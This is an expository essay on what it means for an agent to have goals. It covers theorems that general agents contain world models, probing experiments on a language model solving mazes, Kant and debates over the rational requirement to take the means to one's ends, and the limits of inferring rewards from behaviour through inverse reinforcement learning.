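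Both papers contrast their results with a theorem that Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They actually proved a much weaker result, roughly that one of the best ways to regulate a system is to respond to each of its states in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, so the regulator need not contain any information about the system.

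### What the theorems leave open

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use *world model* for anything from a predictor of actions' consequences to a program that generates video. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each state. They show that an agent's policy contains enough information to work out this estimate, but note that the agent might not use it to plan.

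An enormous table could list a good action for every goal and every history. We could offer it the same bets and recover the same probabilities, although it never predicts anything or compares two courses of action. The theorem would hold even for an agent that was only this table, whereas GPS stores and consults its goals. Brooks could accept the theorem and still deny that intelligent agents need explicit representations.

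The theorem is also less informative about goals than about means. The experimenter supplies the goal, so the result leaves open whether an agent has any goals of its own or how it stores them. The model that the algorithm recovers may also differ from the one the agent believes. A mouse with a mistaken map might plan perfectly according to that map and still fail too often for the theorem to apply. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model instead of the true one.

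*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The theorem requires these agents to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because otherwise an agent could choose a side of every bet by coin toss, win half the time, and reveal nothing about what it knew.

Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that cannot see everything, and remarks that the result is odd. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, it must still encode how likely each state is to follow another, because its goals concern the real states rather than what it observes. There is also no time limit, so after the first action the agent can do no better than wander at random, and it may achieve its goal without ever knowing. If its goals concerned only its observations, it would not need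 to know about the hidden states. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of the agent's observations by repeatedly returning the agent to an earlier situation. *What capable agents must know* concludes more generally that an agent need not make distinctions that its goals never test.

### Looking inside a language model

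To find out whether a system uses a map or a plan, researchers have to look inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, mazes written as text. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

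In mazes where the model needed a key to open a locked door, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, however, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. But the key also seemed to attract the model in a third set of mazes, where two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

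The model mostly fetched the key when it needed it and left it alone when it did not, as we would expect if getting the key was an instrumental goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the exceptions arose because the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to fetch the key partly resembles a habit.

They next trained probes, which are small classifiers that extract information from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted the contents of each square of the maze. It was right about 70% of the time, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39% of the time on mazes where the first reached 76%, so the information does not seem to be stored in a simple form.

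This rough map might explain some of the model's mistakes. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate, which fits the idea that the model was heading for its goal with an imprecise representation of where things were. But with only four directions to choose from, some wrong moves would fit an imprecise map by chance. The real maze also accounted for the model's moves better than the map did. On average across maze sizes, 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze, compared with 83% on the map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced the map to a single best guess for each position. When they allowed several possible positions, the map did better than the real maze, though this may also have given each move more chances to count as right.

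Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The model reasons in words before it acts. The probe was better at predicting the first move when applied after this reasoning, but better at predicting longer sequences when applied before it.

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
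| All of the first five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The map also became harder to read after the model had reasoned, and the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The model may begin with a rough idea of the whole route and then concentrate on its next step, but the evidence for the longer plan is weak. Random guessing is easy to beat because maze routes often continue in the same direction for several squares, and the probe still got the first five moves wrong more than 90% of the time.

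A probe can also find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the model was using the map the probe had found, its moves should have changed to suit the new positions. The moves did not change when the researchers replaced the activity in a single layer at the places the probes had read. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model's answer.

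Other researchers have had more success with a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt report that changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its predictions to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. So the model uses that representation to make its predictions. But it was only predicting legal moves, which a system can do without trying to win.

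## The rational requirement to take the means to one's ends

A person can represent a goal, know which steps lead to it, and still not take them. A smoker who decides to quit but does nothing about it may be in this position. If correspondence between goals and means is understood as a rational requirement, the smoker's inaction is irrational unless he or she drops the plan to quit. Modern discussion of this requirement starts from a few pages by Immanuel Kant.

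### Kant's hypothetical imperative

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative is an instruction to do something as a means to an end, such as to take an entrance exam in order to go to law school. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person's ends are, and Kant thought that moral commands are of this kind. Hypothetical imperatives apply to good and bad ends alike. Kant remarks that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are "of equal worth" insofar as each achieves its aim. A hypothetical imperative no longer applies to someone who gives up the end.

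Kant thought it easy to explain why these imperatives have force. Whoever wills an end, he wrote, also wills the indispensable means that are within their power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He called this claim analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts involved, as does the claim that bachelors are unmarried. To will an end is to think of oneself as causing it, and so as using some means.

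Kant's example is dividing a line into two equal parts by drawing two arcs from its ends. Only geometry can teach us that this method works. But if someone knows that it is the only way, then fully having the will to divide the line includes having the will to draw the arcs.

Kant used "willing" to mean something closer to intending than to wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can coherently want a BMW without intending to do the kind of job that would pay for one. Christine Korsgaard corrected Kant's principle to refer to the means that a person *believes* to be necessary, since people are not incoherent for neglecting a means they have never heard of.

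Kant thought the principle gives no definite commands about happiness. Everyone has happiness as an end, but no one can say exactly what it consists in. Wealth may bring worry and envy, and a long life may be miserable. We can therefore only follow advice that tends to work, such as being frugal and polite. So an end has to be fairly definite before any means to it are necessary.

### Why failure has to be possible

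Without its qualification about reason, Kant's claim would imply that no one can will an end without willing the means. Korsgaard argued in 1997 that there could then be no imperative to will the means, since an imperative is a command to someone who might not follow it.

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, explains the point by distinguishing mistakes from irrationality. Someone who makes a martini with white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a factual mistake, but nothing is wrong with her will. Suppose people always did whatever they believed their ends required. Then anyone who failed to take the means would either have made a mistake like this or not really have had the end. Telling a friend that she ought to see a dentist would only be a prediction that she would go if she understood that her ends required it, not a recommendation. If there is a real requirement to take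 the means, people must be able to fail to do what they believe their ends require.

In an example from John Broome, a man knows that the hotel he is in is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, so the example seems to show that a person can fail to intend the means to an end, and be irrational for it, without having any false beliefs.

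According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finlay and Lee defend the view that this kind of incoherence is impossible. On their view, the man either did not intend to live or did not believe he had to use the window. An apparent failure to take the means would really be a change of mind about the end. Someone who holds this view could accept Korsgaard's reasoning but, unlike her, conclude that there is no requirement to take the means, because no one can violate it.

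This is hard to believe of every case. A man who misses his train because he couldn't face getting up may have packed the night before, and may be angry with himself as he lies in bed. It seems more natural to say that he still intended to catch the train than that he gave up that intention when he needed to get up.

Korsgaard holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means. This keeps the connection between willing an end and willing the means but leaves room for failure, because someone can make the commitment and then break it, as with a promise. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, describes a standard that is built into willing but that not every attempt at willing meets. Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, also finds room for failure in Kant's argument. He thinks that Kant, in analysing what it is to will an end, finds that one *ought* to will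 the means.

### The 9:00 train

Suppose a commuter intends to catch the 9:00 train, believes that this requires leaving home at 8:30, and does not intend to leave. Whether she is irrational depends on some details, which philosophers have worked out with other examples:

- **The means must be necessary.** If she thinks she could also leave at 8:45 and take a taxi, she can decide against leaving at 8:30 without any incoherence.
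- **She must believe that she has to intend the means.** A dentist may believe that pulling a tooth will unavoidably cause pain, but she does not have to intend the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments.
- **She must believe that she has to intend it now.** A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, and at breakfast the commuter can trust herself to decide to leave when the time comes.

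Joseph Raz observed that all these conditions may leave very few opportunities for this kind of incoherence. The clear case is at 8:30, when the commuter believes she will miss the train unless she intends to leave at once.

Even then, she might think she has a tiny chance of catching the train if she stays a little longer. Some philosophers think she could rationally keep her intention in that case. Others would say that catching the train can still be her goal, but that she can no longer rationally intend it.

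Let E be catching the train and M be leaving now. I(E) means that she intends to catch the train, I(M) that she intends to leave, and B that she believes she will catch the train only if she intends to leave now. R[…] means that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets. There are two ways to state the requirement:

Narrow scope: if I(E) and B, then R[I(M)]

Wide scope: R[if I(E) and B, then I(M)]

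On the narrow-scope form, given her intention and belief, rationality requires her to intend to leave. On the wide-scope form, rationality requires her only to avoid this combination: intending to catch the train, believing that she must intend to leave, and not intending to leave. She can avoid it by changing any of the three.

| What she does at 8:30 | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to leave | She meets the requirement | She meets the requirement |
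| Gives up the 9:00 train | The requirement no longer applies to her | She meets the requirement |
| Learns that the train is late, so she need not leave yet | The requirement no longer applies to her | She meets the requirement |
| Changes nothing | She violates it | She violates it |

She is irrational in the same cases under both forms, but the forms differ in whom the requirement covers. The wide-scope form applies to everyone, including people with no plans to travel, who meet it without doing anything.

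### Bootstrapping and the wide scope

The difference matters when the end is wicked. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope form implies that rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the ruler would have made it true that he ought to intend a murder merely by adopting an end that he believes requires it.

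The wide-scope form, which Broome defended in 1999, blocks this conclusion. It implies only that the ruler ought either to give up his intention to stay in power, to revise his belief, or to intend to kill his rival. Similarly, if a town requires anyone who parks in a certain street to have a permit, a driver who has parked there without one does not have to get a permit, since she can move her car.

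Anyone who is incoherent in this way seems to violate some requirement. Broome therefore thought it too weak to say that we merely have some reason to be coherent, which other reasons can outweigh. If the commuter's reason to be coherent were outweighed, she would violate nothing by ignoring it.

Another response is to keep the narrow scope and deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. On this view, the ruler is irrational if he does not intend the murder, but he still ought not to intend it. This leaves it unclear why anyone should care about being rational.

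Kant is often read as holding the wide-scope view, but Schroeder argues that he held the narrow one. Kant said that hypothetical imperatives presuppose that the person has the end. A wide-scope requirement would bind everyone whatever their ends, which would make it a kind of categorical imperative, and Kant thought those much harder to explain. Korsgaard accepts that the general principle of taking the means to one's ends binds all rational beings unconditionally, and concludes that Kant was wrong to think that only morality posed a special problem.

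Schroeder thinks Kant could avoid bootstrapping because, in one sense of "will", no one can will an immoral end. An axe-murderer may choose to kill because he desires to, but he cannot will it in the sense that matters for hypothetical imperatives. Korsgaard gets a similar result by holding that these imperatives apply to us only if the end and the means are both permissible.

Restricting the requirement to permissible ends is problematic because incoherence looks the same in good and bad people. A poisoner who intends to kill his victim but does not intend the means he believes necessary seems to make the same error as a physician who fails to intend the treatment her patient needs. The wide-scope form treats both cases alike, which is a considerable advantage.

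### Objections to the wide scope

The ruler can avoid the requirement to intend murder only by giving up his intention to stay in power or his belief that staying in power requires killing his rival. If he can do neither, he can be coherent only by intending to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains that the bad conclusion, that he ought to intend murder, then returns if we also assume that people ought to take every necessary means to doing what they ought.

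One reply is to reject that assumption, and a well-known example gives some reason to do so. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he must accept the invitation to do it. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. So it may be better for him to decline, even though accepting is a necessary means to what he ought to do.

Michael Bratman offers a different reply. He thinks we have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing ourselves. If the ruler cannot change his ends, he is not governing himself in that area, so the reason does not apply. John Brunero objects that the ruler might not know his ends are fixed, and could deliberate carefully and decide on the murder, which looks like self-government.

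Raz raised a problem that remains even when people can change their minds. He held that if someone has a reason to do one of two things, they have a reason to do each of them, since either would satisfy that reason. The ruler would then have some reason to intend the murder, because that is one way to become coherent. Broome answered with the example of a hungry man who can end his hunger pangs by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. The man's hunger does not seem to give him any reason to kill himself.

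Raz can reply that hunger does give the man a reason to kill himself, but that it sounds odd to mention this reason because others vastly outweigh it. This reply weakens Raz's own objection, because it is just as acceptable to say that coherence gives the ruler a vastly outweighed reason to intend a murder.

Another objection is that, under the wide-scope form, all ways of becoming coherent are equally good. If the commuter stopped believing that she had to leave simply because she was comfortable where she was, she would be coherent but hardly rational. A defender can say that she would meet this requirement but break the requirement to base her beliefs on evidence. That seems right, but then the wide-scope requirement alone does not determine how people should respond when they find they are incoherent.

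### Whether there is a distinct requirement

Raz went further in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). He granted that people who don't take the means to their ends are not functioning well, but denied that this always gives them a reason to change. Good eyesight is valuable because it generally helps us to get around, but it does not follow that seeing well is valuable on every occasion. Likewise, if someone cannot give up an intention to kill his boss, his being good at choosing the means has no value.

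According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main difficulty for this view is that incoherence seems to require a response. If the commuter notices at 8:30 that she still intends to catch the train but not to leave, she feels some pressure to change one intention or the other. Learning that her eyesight is poor would not create that kind of pressure.

Niko Kolodny asked in 2005 what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's broader doubts. A reason to be generally disposed towards coherence would not be enough, because it need not be a reason to be coherent every time. The disposition may not even help us do what we have reason to do, since people can become coherent by giving up the wrong attitude. A reason to be coherent would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together,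 although reasons for belief concern what is true and reasons for action concern what is worth doing.

Kolodny and others have suggested that incoherent people always go wrong in some other way. If the commuter is not going to leave, she will not catch the train, and she ought to realise this. Continuing to intend to catch it is then pointless and has some disadvantage. She therefore has more reason to drop both intentions than to keep only one, whether or not there is a separate requirement to be coherent.

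This argument explains a great deal, but it assumes she ought to know what she does not intend. It also fails to explain why she seems to satisfy a requirement no matter how she becomes coherent. Suppose she really ought to leave, because she has promised to meet someone, but instead she drops her plan to catch the train. She is no longer incoherent, even though she has done the wrong thing.

Kolodny explains that coherence *seems* to matter because, when we call people irrational, we are pointing out what they already think they have reason to do. The commuter thinks she should leave, and we are reminding her of it. But a woman might know that she should give up her intention to kill her boss, and instead form the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. She has gone against her own judgement about what she has reason to do, but she still seems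 to have met some requirement by bringing her means into line with her end.

Several philosophers have proposed reasons for coherence. Besides Bratman's appeal to self-government, Jonathan Way points to the mental effort people waste keeping track of an end while not intending the means. Brunero suggests that incoherence guarantees some failure. Either the commuter misses the train, so her intention fails, or she catches it without intending to leave, so her belief was false.

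Brunero's suggestion fits the murderer as well as the commuter, and it explains why changing any one of the three attitudes could be the remedy. It does not obviously show that a murderer has a reason to make his attitudes succeed together, so Raz could accept it as an account of what functioning well involves.

Other philosophers try to derive the requirement from requirements on belief. If intending to catch the train involves believing one will catch it, the commuter's beliefs commit her to concluding that she intends to leave. But people can intend to do something without believing they will do it. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows that he tends to ride on autopilot and may ride past it. He would still be incoherent if he refused to take a turn he thought was necessary to get there.

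### Weakness of will

Rage, depression, distraction and grief can stop people from intending the means to their ends without giving them any false beliefs. Philosophers often discuss such cases as examples of weakness of will, which usually means acting against one's judgement about what is best. But a man who thinks he should not smoke, yet intends to have a cigarette and lights it, is weak-willed even though he has taken the means to his end. If he intended to smoke but could not be bothered to find his lighter, he would be incoherent as well.

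Korsgaard thinks that people must see an end as good in some way to will it. R. Jay Wallace objects that someone can have an end and see nothing good in it. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* (2001), he proposes that people have a distinct capacity for choice, which beliefs and desires alone do not explain. If people can choose against their judgement, they can also be better or worse at taking the means to what they have chosen.

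Korsgaard thinks people can still have an end if they occasionally fail to take the means to it, but not if they always fail. She argues that someone who is always "derailed by timidity, idleness, or depression" never really wills anything, because one desire after another controls him. Kolodny and others reply that this gives people a reason to avoid constant failure but no reason to avoid failing once. That is a good objection to her explanation of why we should always take the means, but it does not affect her claim that someone who never took them would have no will at all.

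Dennett's method of crediting people with goals also allows for some lapses, but counting lapses is a poor way to decide whether someone still has an end. Two smokers may both have failed to quit every year for ten years. One avoids friends who smoke and throws away his lighter, but buys another on a bad day. The other announces each January that he is quitting and does nothing more. The first has failed to take one necessary means, but his intention to quit still affects what he does and which plans he rules out. It is hard to say what makes the second smoker's aim an intention rather than a wish.

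A wish to quit may still be a goal in the everyday sense. People can want something for years without doing anything about it, and the requirement doesn't make them irrational, because it applies only to what they intend. So how much a person can fail to act on a goal and still have it depends on whether they intend it or only want it.

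## Whether a goal can be identified without assuming that the means fit it

Someone who sees only that a man smokes cannot tell whether he is failing to quit or doing what he wants. To decide, an observer has to assume something about how well the man's actions suit his goals. Perhaps every attribution of a goal depends on such an assumption. AI researchers have examined this idea in detail, because they cannot write a program that infers goals from behaviour without specifying how the two are related.

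### A utility function for any behaviour

Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. It hardly seems to have a goal, but we can still describe it as maximising a utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action the robot could take next, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 if it would not

The robot scores 1 at every step. Anything that acted differently would score less, so by this standard twitching is the best possible policy. The same method gives a utility function for any other system whose next action is determined by what has happened so far.

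Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising one does not make a system goal-directed. Like the desires we could invent for Dennett's lectern, the function is also useless for prediction, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down.

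The recipe depends on letting the utility function refer to the robot's own actions. Suppose instead that we allow only utilities that depend on where a system is, and that a mouse keeps circling through three squares although it could stop at any of them. If it valued one square more than the others, it would do better to stay there, so the only utilities that fit its behaviour rate all three equally. The circling then suggests that the mouse is not trying to be in any particular square. But to learn this, we had to assume that its goals could only be about where it is, and that it would stay in a square it preferred.

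### What consistent choices show

Shah was answering coherence arguments. Suppose a woman will pay a penny to swap brie for cheddar, another to swap cheddar for gouda, and a third to swap gouda for brie. After three swaps she has her brie back and is three pennies poorer. She needs consistent preferences to be safe from such losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. A very capable AI system would presumably avoid losses like the woman's, so some people concluded that it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

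The swaps are a loss only if the woman cares about the cheese and money she ends up with. If she enjoys swapping cheese, the afternoon may be worth three pennies to her. An observer who treats whole histories as the outcomes can always describe her as consistent, because she never faces exactly the same choice twice. So coherence arguments show how an agent that already cares about results should pursue them, but they do not imply that an agent cares about results.

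Another reason to expect AI systems to care about results is that developers train many of them by rewarding results, which tends to eliminate policies that go round in circles. This is a good argument, but it rests mainly on a fact about training rather than a theorem about consistency. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the coherence arguments still push systems towards having goals. This is plausible for a system that already has some preferences about outcomes, since its inconsistencies make it lose something it values, but not for the twitching robot, which has no such preferences.

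### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards: it starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to learn skills from an expert or to find out what a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, and worked out which rewards would make it so. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

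(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π and P_a give the chances of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Under this condition, the agent cannot gain in any state by taking another action once and then returning to its policy.

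Many rewards usually meet this condition. Suppose a mouse in a row of three squares always goes left, stays at the left end once there, and has γ = 0.5. A reward of 1 on the left and nothing elsewhere would explain this, and so would a reward of 1 on the left and 0.4 on the right. With the second reward, a mouse on the right would collect 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 0.8 by staying and 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 by going left. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because all policies are then equally good.

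Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward for which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects one reward, but it gives no evidence that the mouse is indifferent to the square on the right.

### Changing the maze

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity by watching the same agent in several environments. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, often passing through another square, y. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. The experimenter can find out by rearranging the walls. In one maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which also gives some idea of how much more it values x.

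With complete control over how actions move the agent between squares, an experimenter could measure every reward in two stages:

1. Pair off the squares and let the agent choose which of each pair to stay in for good. The winners go through to the next round, and the last one left is the best square. Find the worst square in the same way.
2. In every other square, offer the agent a choice between staying for good and a gamble that sends it for good to the best square with probability q, or otherwise to the worst. If it stays, its square is worth at least q on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjust q and repeat.

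One environment can test many squares at once, and each repetition in the second stage halves the uncertainty. For 16 squares, it takes four experiments to find the best, four to find the worst, and seven more to measure the rest to within 0.01.

Some ambiguity remains because rewards, like utilities, have no fixed scale. Amin and Singh reasonably treat the scale as a choice of units. They also set aside the possibility that the reward is zero everywhere, which no experiment can rule out.

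Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible worked much better. But all of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every maze.

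### Three mice that act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that an agent's means fit its goal. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and reflects the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

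They prove that, for any policy and any reward, some planner leads from one to the other. The proof is very short: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So behaviour alone does not rule out any reward. Three mice that all walk up to the cheese illustrate the problem:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Takes the action that is best for its goal | Goes to the cheese |
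| To avoid cheese | Takes the action that is worst for its goal | Goes to the cheese |
| Nothing | Follows the rule "go to the cheese" | Goes to the cheese |

Moving the cheese does not tell the three mice apart, because all of them follow it. Someone who ran Amin and Singh's experiments on the mouse that hates cheese would conclude that it liked cheese best. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner p and the reward R leaves behaviour unchanged.

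Even if the mice could talk, asking them what their goals were would not help. Their answers would be more behaviour, and a mouse that always chose the worst means to its goal would, if it wanted to be understood, say the opposite of what it meant. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this by assuming that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including what it would say.

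The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who cannot rule out any reward. Whatever the helper does, under some reward it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Given any planner and reward that fit, a program can produce the policy by applying one to the other, which takes few extra instructions. Given the policy, it takes few more to write "do this whatever the reward" and set the reward to zero. Therefore

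K(agent that wants nothing) ≤ K(policy) + c₁ ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. So no explanation can be much simpler than the one on which the agent wants nothing. Nor can simplicity distinguish the mouse that loves cheese from the one that hates it, since turning one explanation into the other takes only two minus signs.

The constants are small only in a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single symbol, but they would already have to know that explanation.

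Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than these empty ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to separate the effect of the digits from how much they liked chocolate.

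This may be consistent with the case of AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo's goal is much easier to describe than its network. The shortest program that reproduces AlphaGo's moves might itself search for winning moves, and an observer could call that program a fixed rule and say that AlphaGo has no goal.

Dennett would probably say that a system that reliably searches for winning moves wants to win, whatever we call it, and that the three mice are the same mouse described in three ways. This is persuasive for the mouse that follows a rule, at least if the rule covers every way of moving the cheese. It is harder to accept for the mouse that hates cheese, if we think cheese could make a mouse miserable. To find out whether cheese does this, we would have to look beyond the mouse's choices, for example at what happens inside it.

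### How exact the assumption has to be

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to identify a goal, an observer needs assumptions that do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions" are about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. When economists infer people's preferences from their purchases, for example, they assume that people buy rationally. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

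A common refinement is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But many human mistakes are systematic. If a man lights a cigarette every evening against his own plans, a program built on this assumption will count each cigarette as further evidence that he wants to smoke. Some researchers have inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they had to choose which biases to look for.

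Small errors in the assumption can lead to large errors about the goal. Suppose a mouse is just as likely to go for a crumb one step away as for a larger piece of cheese four steps away. If a reward loses half its value with each step, the larger piece must be worth 2³ = 8 crumbs to the mouse. If it loses only a tenth, the larger piece is worth 1/0.9³, or about 1.4 crumbs. An observer who assumed the wrong rate would badly misjudge how much the mouse values the larger piece. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study how wrong a model of the agent can be before it leads to errors like this.

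### Predicting an agent in new conditions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system always chooses what is best according to its own world model, and that this model is accurate about what its actions do in the conditions where we have watched it. Even these strong assumptions leave a lot open about what the system will choose in other conditions.

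Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Half of these patients did well on A, and all of them did well on B. The AI now has to treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone that blood pressure. The training data show nothing about how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so the AI might believe anything about them. If it expects B to do better by Δ, measured as a share of all patients, then

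Δ = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) ± 0.6, which is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8

We therefore cannot tell which treatment the AI would choose. If that blood pressure had occurred in more than two thirds of the training patients, with the same results, Δ would have to be positive and we could rule out A.

Bellot and colleagues also weaken their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the lowest possible value of Δ falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI has come to pursue its own idea of health, which agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases we count as healthy, they can guarantee only that Δ is at least −0.64. If we assume no connection between its goal and ours, the lower bound drops to −1, the worst possible value, and we learn nothing from what we have seen it do. The same happens if the AI learns that conditions have changed but we have no idea how.

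### What infants expect

People seem to credit others with goals easily, and they often agree on what those goals are. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Experiments with infants suggest what one of them might be.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. They then removed the barrier. Sometimes the small circle went straight to the large one, and sometimes it jumped as before, though nothing was in the way. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path.

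A control group first watched the same jump with no barrier in the way. These infants looked about equally long at both tests. Csibra (2003), who worked on the original study, explains in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that the barrier was still on the screen for this group, but behind the small circle. In a later study, nine-month-olds responded as the one-year-olds had, with differences significant at the 5% level or better, but six-month-olds did not.

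Csibra concludes that infants link an action, a goal and the surroundings by assuming that the action is an efficient way to reach the goal there, so they can work out one of the three from the other two. In another animation, a large ball chased a small one and took a detour round a gap too narrow for it. One-year-olds never saw the large ball catch the small one. But when the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour, as if they had understood that it was trying to catch the small one.

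Infants might identify goals without thinking about minds at all. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side", and argues that children begin with the first kind, which does not mention what anyone wants.

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accept that the infants attributed a goal to the circle, but deny that the infants assumed it was rational. They argue that infants expect anything with a goal to have the motor skill to adjust its movements when its target or a barrier moves. They object that if infants credited only rational things with goals, no agent could be irrational. They also ask whether infants would still see a goal if the circle jumped higher than it needed to or turned somersaults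 on the way.

This is a fair criticism of the word "rational", but expecting something to adjust its movements to suit its goal is still expecting its means to fit the goal. The control group is harder for Premack and Premack to explain. Those infants saw the circle reach the same target by the same path every time, but showed no sign of expecting it to take a shorter one. Premack and Premack say that only further experiments can show which paths lead infants to see a goal. But the control result is weak evidence, because infants who look equally long at two events may still have attributed some goal to the circle, such as jumping.

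### The observer and the agent

An observer can identify a goal without assuming that the means fit it. Someone who knew that a mouse always chose the worst means to its goals could work out those goals just as well, by reversing the usual inference. But an observer does need some assumption about how goals lead to actions, and neither watching behaviour nor preferring simpler explanations can supply it. In practice, one-year-olds and the designers of inverse reinforcement learning programs assume that actions mostly suit goals. This assumption still allows for particular mistakes, as when we decide that a smoker wants to quit.

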